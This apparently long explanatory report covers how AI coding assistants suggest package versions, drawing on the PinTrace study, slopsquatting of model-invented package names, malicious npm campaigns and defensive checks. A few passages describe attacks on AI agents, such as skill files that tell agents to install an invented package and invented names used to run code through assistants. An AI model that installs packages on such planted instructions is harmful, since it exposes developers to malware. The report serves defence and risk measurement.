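MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest pass rate, 19.70%, but that figure makes its package versions look worse than they were. In 337 of its tasks, the first error was broken Python syntax, which is unrelated to package versions. If all of those tasks had otherwise passed, its rate would have been 53.4%.

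If the installed release lacks a function that the code calls, Python normally doesn't report the problem until it reaches that line, which may be after customers have started using the program. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming problems with tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 48.76% of them when it listed its packages in a requirements file, usually without versions, but only 7.32% when it wrote versions beside the imports. In the second format, 611 of the 724 tasks stopped before any test ran, mostly because packages failed to install. GPT-5.4 passed about 48% in both formats.

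The static checker also rejected some code that worked. More than a third of the GPT-5.4 tasks it rejected passed all their tests.

How often a suggestion fails also depends on the developer's Python version. On the BigCodeBench tasks, 87.95% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers passed the static checks with Python 3.10, but only 21.89% did with Python 3.12. GPT-5.4's pass rate did not drop sharply until Python 3.14, when it fell from 78.72% to 27.80%. Python 3.14 came out in October 2025, so PinTrace's main results, which use Python 3.12, may understate how often these suggestions fail for developers with an up-to-date installation.

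An older Python isn't safer, though. It lets more of the old releases install, along with any flaws they have.

### Would a neighbouring version have worked?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the version numbers caused the installation failures by taking tasks that had failed to install and changing the versions but not the code. They used only tasks in which none of the suggested versions had a known vulnerability, so that a repair could not also be a security fix. For each failing package, they tried up to three releases before the suggested one and up to three after, with at most 40 combinations per task.

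Across all ten models, the change fixed the installation in 746 of 1,657 eligible tasks, or 45%. The rate was 17.19% for GPT-5.4 and highest for Qwen3-30B, at 55.00%. In 526 of the 746 fixed tasks, the code also passed the static checker. Only five repairs introduced a new known vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues conclude that version choice is the primary cause of the installation failures. The experiment supports this for the 45%, where nothing else changed, but leaves the cause of the other 55% open. Some of those tasks may have needed a release further away or a combination that the researchers didn't try, so the true share caused by version choice could be higher.

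The result is mildly encouraging for developers. Installations often fail because of a small mistake, and switching to a nearby release often fixes the problem.

### Vulnerable versions install without a warning

A failed installation can also keep a vulnerable version out of a program, at least until somebody fixes the error. PinTrace's results show how often this happened. All the figures below are shares of the 1,000 tasks, with versions written beside the imports:

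| Model | Passed static checks | Failed to install | Vulnerable version, passed checks | Vulnerable version, failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.20% | 12.4% | 26.30% | 19.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.60% | 34.3% | 24.10% | 26.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.00% | 24.1% | 18.80% | 31.70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.40% | 47.2% | 15.10% | 36.60% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.70% | 40.0% | 7.60% | 44.50% |

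GPT-5.4 was the best of the ten models at choosing versions that worked, and it also had the highest share of tasks in which a vulnerable version passed every check. In 57% of its tasks with a vulnerable version, the developer got no sign of a problem, compared with 15% for MiniMax-M2.5. If models get better at choosing compatible versions but not at avoiding known vulnerabilities, developers will see fewer errors and install more vulnerable versions.

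### Can an attacker use the flaw?

A vulnerable version endangers a program only if the program runs the flawed part of the package. Security engineers call such code "reachable". An attacker must also be able to send input to that code, and the program's settings must not block the attack.

For example, one flaw in requests 2.31.0, the version models suggest most often, affects programs that turn off certificate checking for the first request in a session (CVE-2024-35195). Later requests to the same site then skip the check too, even if the programmer has turned it back on. A program that never turns the check off isn't affected, but a scanner will flag it anyway.

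PinTrace doesn't check whether the code calls the affected function, so it doesn't measure how often the flaws are reachable. Amod Gupta of Endor Labs estimates that in at least 90% of cases, the application never uses the affected code. That is the best available guide, though it isn't specific to AI suggestions.

Even if Gupta is right, a version with many flaws can still be a serious risk. For example, `cryptography==41.0.3` has seven known CVEs. If each had an independent 90% chance of being unreachable, the probability that at least one was reachable would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. At 95%, it would be about 30%. These figures are rough because flaws in the same package often affect related functions, so their chances of being reachable aren't independent.

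Reachability can also change, because a developer who later adds a feature may start using the vulnerable part of a package without changing the package's version.

### A version with no recorded flaws may still be unsafe

Vulnerability databases contain only what somebody has found and reported. Log4Shell was in Log4j from 2013 but wasn't disclosed until 2021, so a lookup during those eight years would have missed it. Few people examine obscure packages, so one with a clean record may still have vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

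Malicious packages often have no CVE number. Sonatype found that GPT-5 had recommended the hijacked color 5.0.1 and also color-string 2.1.1, which the same attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency from browser wallets.

Both malicious releases were newer than GPT-5's training data, so the model had probably guessed their version numbers from earlier ones. Such a guess usually matches no release or an ordinary one, but in both these cases it matched malware.

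These recommendations came from a test, and Sonatype doesn't report that anyone followed them. npm removed the malicious releases within hours of the attack in September 2025, so a developer who tried to install one later would probably have got an error, unless their company's own package store still had a copy.

GPT-5 also recommended sweetalert2 11.21.2, which Sonatype classes as protestware. Its maintainers had added an anti-war message for people who visit Russian websites with their browser set to Russian. This is far less harmful than theft, but a company might still not want the message on its website.

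### Registering a name that an AI invented

Trying to install a package that a model invented causes a harmless error until somebody registers the name. Anyone can claim an unused name in a public registry, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled package names.

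In *Slopsquatting*, Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research agent to write a small web application. The code crashed, and the agent advised installing a package called starlette-reverse-proxy. No such package existed on PyPI, so the installation failed. If an attacker had already registered the name, the same command would have installed the attacker's code, and checking that the package existed would not have caught the problem.

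*We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen and colleagues, was an early large study of how often models invent package names. It covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. On average, 19.7% of the suggested packages did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

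When the researchers repeated a question ten times, 43% of the invented package names appeared every time, and only 39% never reappeared. An attacker can therefore learn many of the names that other people will get by asking a model common programming questions, without seeing anyone's conversations.

Invented version numbers are harder to exploit because normally only a package's maintainers can publish new releases. Li and Gao describe an exception in GitHub Actions, where a version can be just a label in the plugin's code repository. They argue that an outsider could create the missing version by proposing a change with that label, although a careful maintainer might refuse it. If the model has invented the GitHub account as well, anyone can register it and publish whatever they like.

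### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers have shown several times that people and AI agents will install packages under these names. In an experiment published in March 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting in place of the real package, huggingface_hub. His package, which contained no harmful code, got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Alibaba had copied the command to install it into the instructions for one of its projects.

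AI probably wasn't responsible for all 30,000 downloads. The real package installs a command called huggingface-cli, so people could easily have guessed the wrong name by themselves.

The react-codeshift case is better evidence that AI can spread a bad package name. In October 2025, a model seems to have combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories referred to the invented package, and some included instructions for AI agents to install it, as The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reported. Developers had spread the name by copying each other's skill files, which are written instructions for agents. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could.

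In July 2026, researchers went further in another demonstration, using invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*).

### Has anyone been attacked this way?

The evidence for real attacks is weaker. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, a campaign it named PhantomRaven. Each package's manifest contained a web address, and npm fetched more code from there and ran it during installation. The package itself looked like a harmless one-line program with no dependencies. The owner of the address could change the fetched code at any time, so pinning the package's version would not have kept its behavior from changing.

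Koi Security says the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, such as `unused-imports` for the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, and that victims installed them on an AI's recommendation. It gives no example of a model suggesting any of the names. People also leave out prefixes like `eslint-plugin-`, and Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, say the attacker chose some of the campaign's later names in the hope that developers would do this. Other names copied those of companies' private packages, an older kind of attack that doesn't need AI.

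It is also unclear whether PhantomRaven was an attack. Misal and Raj, who work at Endor Labs, found 88 more packages from the same author, who then told them that the aim was to show companies their weaknesses. They found that the code collected email addresses and details of computers and build systems, but apparently no passwords or other secrets, although Koi Security had reported the theft of npm tokens and GitHub credentials. Only the server's address in the code changed between waves, so Misal and Raj's finding probably applies to the first wave as well. They still object to the author's methods, because the packages contained no notice that users were part of an experiment.

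A campaign in August 2026 was much more clearly malicious, but its link to AI is doubtful. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes 788 packages that install a program for controlling the victim's computer. Despite its title, the article says the package names may be randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* covers the same campaign and describes the names as automated combinations of words, without mentioning names invented by AI. One package is called dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, a name that a coding assistant seems unlikely to suggest.

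None of these reports identifies a person or company that installed malware because an AI model had invented a package name. Such cases would be hard to find, since a registry's download count doesn't show whether the name came from an AI, a colleague or a typing mistake.

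## Which checks make AI suggestions safer, and by how much?

Giving a model a list of vetted versions works much better than telling it to avoid known flaws. In PinTrace, the list cut GPT-5.4's vulnerability rate by about three-quarters, while the instruction barely changed it. Letting an agent look up versions also helps, but agents don't always do so, and most of the published results come from companies that sell lookup tools.

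### Asking for safe versions or supplying them

Wang and colleagues repeated the PinTrace tasks with three changes to the prompt that asks for a version beside each import:

1. They told the model to avoid versions with known CVEs, without giving it any data.
2. They listed a vetted version for each library. This was the newest release with no known CVE or, if there was none, the release with the fewest.
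3. They supplied the same list plus API documentation, in the form of up to 20 function signatures (a function's name and the inputs it accepts) from each vetted release.

The table gives the share of valid versions with a known vulnerability for five of the ten models:

| Model | Original prompt | Safety instruction | Vetted versions | Vetted versions and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.51% | 38.39% | 9.98% | 10.47% |
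| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.58% | 46.55% | 11.99% | 14.88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.13% | 42.76% | 12.83% | 11.55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.76% | 40.90% | 19.34% | 17.91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.85% | 32.23% | 22.17% | 24.00% |

GPT-5.4's two-point improvement from the safety instruction could be chance, because each model answered each question only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6's eight-point rise, the largest change in either direction, is harder to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues don't mention it when they name the models whose rates stayed level or rose.

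The instruction did affect Claude's choices. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the share of its answers that passed their tests rose from 7.32% to 23.62%, probably because more of the packages installed. Claude may have switched to newer releases that work with current Python but still have known vulnerabilities, though this is a guess because the study doesn't give release dates for these runs.

Vetted versions were also less likely than the latest releases to have a known vulnerability. When nearly all the versions in GPT-5.4's requirements files were latest releases, about 22% had a known vulnerability, compared with about 10% with the vetted list.

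These results are close to a best case, because the researchers used the same vulnerability data to choose the vetted versions and to grade the answers. In practice, a vetted list starts to go out of date as soon as someone finds a new flaw.

Some risk remained because 8.67% of the libraries had no release free of known CVEs, and because the models added libraries that weren't on the list and chose those versions from memory. Wang and colleagues treat 8.67% as the lowest possible vulnerability rate and attribute the excess in all ten models to the added libraries. But the 8.67% appears to count each library once, while the vulnerability rate counts a library every time a model uses it. If a popular library has no clean release, the lowest possible rate is higher than 8.67%, and the models are responsible for less of the excess.

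Supplying versions also made the code more likely to work. With the vetted list, 90.48% of Claude's BigCodeBench answers passed the static checks, up from 16.16%, and 45.87% passed their tests, up from 7.32%. In this experiment the model knew the version before it wrote the code, whereas swapping in a safer version afterward can break the code.

GPT-5.4 gained less because most of its versions had already installed correctly. Its static pass rate rose from 77.35% to 91.27%, but its test pass rate fell slightly, from 48.62% to 46.67%. That fall may not be real, because the two sets of tasks seem to differ. The percentages for the vetted runs fit a total of 630 tasks, not the 724 in the original runs. The result for Claude still holds, since its test pass rate would be about 40% even if all 94 missing tasks had failed.

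The documentation helped little, raising static pass rates by at most about two points, while Claude's test pass rate fell by four. The researchers selected its function signatures by matching them against the words of the question. A question usually describes the programmer's goal, so the search often found functions that the code didn't need. Some signatures may also have conflicted with what the model had learned from another release. Function signatures contain no information about vulnerabilities, so they had no obvious way to lower the vulnerability rate.

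Documentation also had less left to fix, because about 57% of failures in GPT-5.4's original run came from code that ran but gave the wrong answer.

### Letting an agent look versions up

Endor Labs' test in the Cursor editor is the best-known evidence that tools help. Plate and Compagna advertise a "3X" improvement in safety, which Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports as a rise in the share of safe suggestions from roughly 20% to 57%. That is 2.85 times as many safe suggestions, but the share of bad ones fell by a little less than half, from 80% to 43%. If an agent suggested five dependencies and each had an independent 57% chance of being safe, all five would be safe only about 6% of the time.

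The 57% probably understates what a lookup can achieve, because the models in that test often didn't call the tools they had. A team can avoid this problem by running the check automatically on every suggestion instead of relying on the model to call the tool.

Asking for safe versions seems to have helped more in Cursor than in PinTrace. This may be because an agent with a vulnerability tool can use it to check versions, and PinTrace's models had nothing to consult. But Resilient Cyber doesn't specify whether the agent had tools in those runs.

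Sonatype also tested GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with access to Sonatype Guide, a service that returns a ranked list of possible upgrades with their vulnerability counts and likely breaking changes. The model could answer with or without calling the service. On 397 components, the share of suggested versions that did not exist fell from 88.9% (about 353) without access to 6.8% (about 27) with it. For Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, the share was 32.0% on the same components without the service.

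The 88.9% rate is atypical even for GPT-5 Nano, because Sonatype deliberately chose hard cases, including about 220 components for which the same model had already invented a version. That choice can't explain the whole improvement, since the model failed again on nearly all the components when it had no tool. The 27 remaining invented versions probably came from cases where GPT-5 Nano didn't call the tool or didn't use its result.

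With the tool, GPT-5 Nano's choices had 19 fewer Critical and 38 fewer High vulnerabilities than those of Claude Opus 4.6. Sonatype doesn't publish the totals, so readers can't calculate the percentage reduction. It also didn't test a free alternative, such as looking packages up on PyPI and then in OSV. The experiment is good evidence that current data helps, but it doesn't show that a team needs to buy Sonatype's data.

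In spring 2025, Park tested whether live lookups reduce invented package names. Eleven models without tools wrote code for 100 web-development tasks. Park then gave the ten tasks with the most invented names to Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, which could search the web and read current documentation, invented even fewer. Some of its errors came from taking a name from a JavaScript project and using it for Python without checking PyPI.

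Park's test is weaker evidence than the others. Even without tools, models would tend to do better on a second attempt at tasks where they first did unusually badly. The count of invented names may also be too high, because one of Park's examples, `opentelemetry`, is a real Python import name, although the package that provides it is called `opentelemetry-api`.

### Where the "roughly 70%" comes from

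The "roughly 70%" improvement that CleanStart credits to live registry data probably comes from Sonatype's estimate of 60–70%, but no model received live data in that calculation. Sonatype worked it out like this:

1. It took the upgrades that seven models had recommended without live data, and counted the Critical and High vulnerabilities that would remain if a team followed them. If a recommended version didn't exist, the component stayed on its current version.
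2. It replaced the models' recommendations with versions chosen by its own method, called Hybrid.
3. It counted the vulnerabilities again and treated the difference as avoidable.

The count fell 59% for GPT-5, from about 10,830 to 4,430, and 69% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from about 14,325 to 4,430. The final count is the same because the second step discards the model's advice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 shows the largest improvement only because its initial advice was the worst.

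The similar percentages compare each model with Sonatype's method, though Sonatype presents them as evidence that every model benefits from good data. A model that picked versions at random would also end up at 4,430.

The executive summary says "safe, non-breaking upgrades" could remove the 60–70%, but Hybrid doesn't always choose non-breaking upgrades. It does so when one with a perfect security score is available, and otherwise takes the highest-scoring version even if it breaks existing code. Some of the reduction could therefore require developers to rewrite some of their code. Sonatype is also inconsistent about the remaining vulnerabilities. The summary says about 10% have no safe upgrade path and another 20% need an engineering decision, but a later passage says none of them have a path forward.

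If this is CleanStart's source, CleanStart misstates more than what was counted and which data Sonatype used. The reduction was an estimate of what better choices would achieve, not the result of connecting models to a database, and "roughly 70%" is the top of the range. CiOL repeats the claim that the reduction came from connecting AI systems to live package data, but sensibly adds that teams still need security checks, compatibility tests and human review.

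Endor Labs' *Introducing AURI Fix for Open Source* reports that upgrades can safely fix only 10% of the open-source vulnerabilities in companies' codebases, while changes to a company's own code can mitigate 82%. The 10% isn't directly comparable with Sonatype's figure, though the two seem to conflict. Sonatype counted serious flaws in direct dependencies after a model's advice, while Endor Labs described open-source vulnerabilities in general. Endor Labs may also define "safely" more strictly, since Sonatype's figure includes upgrades that can break code.

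Each figure suits the product its publisher sells. Sonatype sells upgrade recommendations, and Endor Labs published the 10% figure to launch a product that offers other fixes. Both companies also sell the kind of tool that did well in their tests. In March, Endor Labs (2026) launched AURI, which supplies security data to coding agents. In May, Endor Labs (2026) added a package firewall that blocks malicious packages before they reach a developer or agent. PinTrace's results matter more because they come from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not from a security company.

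### Checking one suggestion

A developer can do most of these checks for free. Suppose an assistant suggests `cryptography==41.0.3`, the encryption library version with seven known CVEs in PinTrace's data:

| Step | Result for cryptography 41.0.3 | What the step catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the package and its publisher | Passes: it is the Python Cryptographic Authority's package | Invented and lookalike names | A real project that an attacker has taken over |
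| 2. Confirm the version | Passes: it came out on 1 August 2023 | Invented versions, such as opencv-python 4.8.0 | Any flaw in a real version |
| 3. Query a vulnerability database | Fails: seven known CVEs | Recorded flaws | Undiscovered flaws and new malware |
| 4. Resolve and check transitive dependencies | Adds cffi and pycparser, which need their own lookups | Flaws in packages that nobody named | Software copied inside a package |
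| 5. Install in isolation | Passes: it installs without error | Version conflicts and packages too old for the Python release | Malware that does nothing visible |
| 6. Run the program's tests | Passes if the code suits this release | Missing functions and changed behaviour | Problems in code that no test runs |
| 7. Record exact versions | Gives everyone the same release | Unplanned changes later | Flaws found after the check |

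Only the third step rejects this version. A developer who did the other six carefully would still install all seven vulnerabilities.

A PyPI search is not enough for the first step because, as Park warns, an attacker may already have registered an invented name. Starting from the project's own website or code repository and following its link to the registry is safer. For cryptography, the developer should check that the website and repository lead to the same package. A package that appeared last week, has no source code or copies another project's description needs a much closer look.

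When the third step fails, the developer has to choose another version and start again from the second step. Version 41.0.6 fixed the certificate bug, but that was only one of the seven flaws, and researchers may have found others since, so the developer should look up the latest release too. If every release has a known flaw, the developer has to choose between the least dangerous release and a different library, and it helps to check whether the program uses the vulnerable code.

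The fourth step can overlook flaws in software bundled inside a package. The copy of OpenSSL inside cryptography doesn't appear in Python's list of dependencies, so a tool that checks only that list would miss it. The flaws show up in this case because somebody recorded them under cryptography itself.

For Python, the free program pip-audit can do the third and fourth steps together. Wang and colleagues recommend adding it to the software's build and test process. Some packages run code while the installer works out their dependencies, so it is best to confirm the publisher first and run the audit in an isolated environment.

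Python's virtual environments don't provide enough isolation for an unfamiliar package. They keep one project's packages apart from another's, but a package's code can still read the developer's files and passwords. A container or temporary virtual machine without access to passwords or company systems is safer, though a container does not block every attack.

For the last step, the most useful record is a lock file, which lists every package and its exact version, including transitive ones. Many lock files also contain a hash of each download, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone replaces the download, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. A hash doesn't help if the original download was malicious, or if the package fetches more code from elsewhere during installation. The team also needs to repeat the vulnerability lookup regularly. For example, version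 41.0.3 would have passed in early August 2023 and failed seven weeks later.

### What coding agents check by default

An agent finds out that a version doesn't exist when the installation fails, but only some installers warn it about a vulnerable one. npm normally prints a count of known vulnerabilities after an installation, but Python's pip doesn't. Even with npm, the agent has to read the warning and act on it.

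In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's support staff told Wang and colleagues that "right now there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions". That reply was about the models' suggestions, and Wang and colleagues didn't test coding agents, so a newer agent may have one. The add-ons on sale in 2026 suggest that many companies still need to supply this check themselves, but the add-ons don't show how often an agent looks up vulnerabilities by default.

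In July, the software company Red Hat released version 1.0 of a free extension for VS Code, Cursor and similar editors. It checks the dependencies in a manifest, including transitive ones, for known vulnerabilities and can suggest a safer version. The scan starts when somebody opens the manifest in the editor, so the extension may not give a warning if an agent edits the file and the developer never opens it. It also skips packages used only for development and testing, although malware in one of those can still harm the developer's computer.

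A check in the automated build avoids this weakness because it runs on every proposed change, whether a person or a tool made it. The build can block a change that adds a version with a serious known flaw until someone fixes it or approves an exception. Plate and Compagna similarly advise companies to treat AI-generated code as untrusted outside code and to review and scan it as they do people's work.

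### Vetting common components in advance

CleanStart proposes doing much of this work before anyone asks for a dependency, starting with the components that a company reuses most. That is a sensible order because if 50 teams use the same library, one assessment can replace 50. An agent can then choose from the approved versions instead of relying on memory. Because AI suggestions cluster around a few popular releases, even a short list of approved versions could prevent many vulnerable suggestions.

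PinTrace's vetted versions are the closest thing to a test of this proposal. They also show its main weakness, because models added libraries that weren't on the list. A company therefore has to enforce the list, for example by making agents install from an internal registry of only approved packages. Developers then need a quick way to request new packages, or they will look for ways around the list.

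A short list also covers less of a program than it may seem to. According to the figures in Mitchell's article, developers directly added about 425 of an average application's 1,180 components, and the other 755 came with other packages. Vetting 50 libraries protects an application only if the company also vets everything those libraries bring with them. Components that developers copied in by hand would bypass an internal registry.

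CleanStart doesn't include compatibility in the evidence it wants for each component. A central team could not fully check compatibility because it depends on the program using the component, so each team would still have to run its own tests. CleanStart accepts that approved components need continued review.

CleanStart sells a library service based on this approach, but its announcement gives no before-and-after results. A company could measure the effect by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the approved list, then counting the missing and vulnerable versions it suggests each time.
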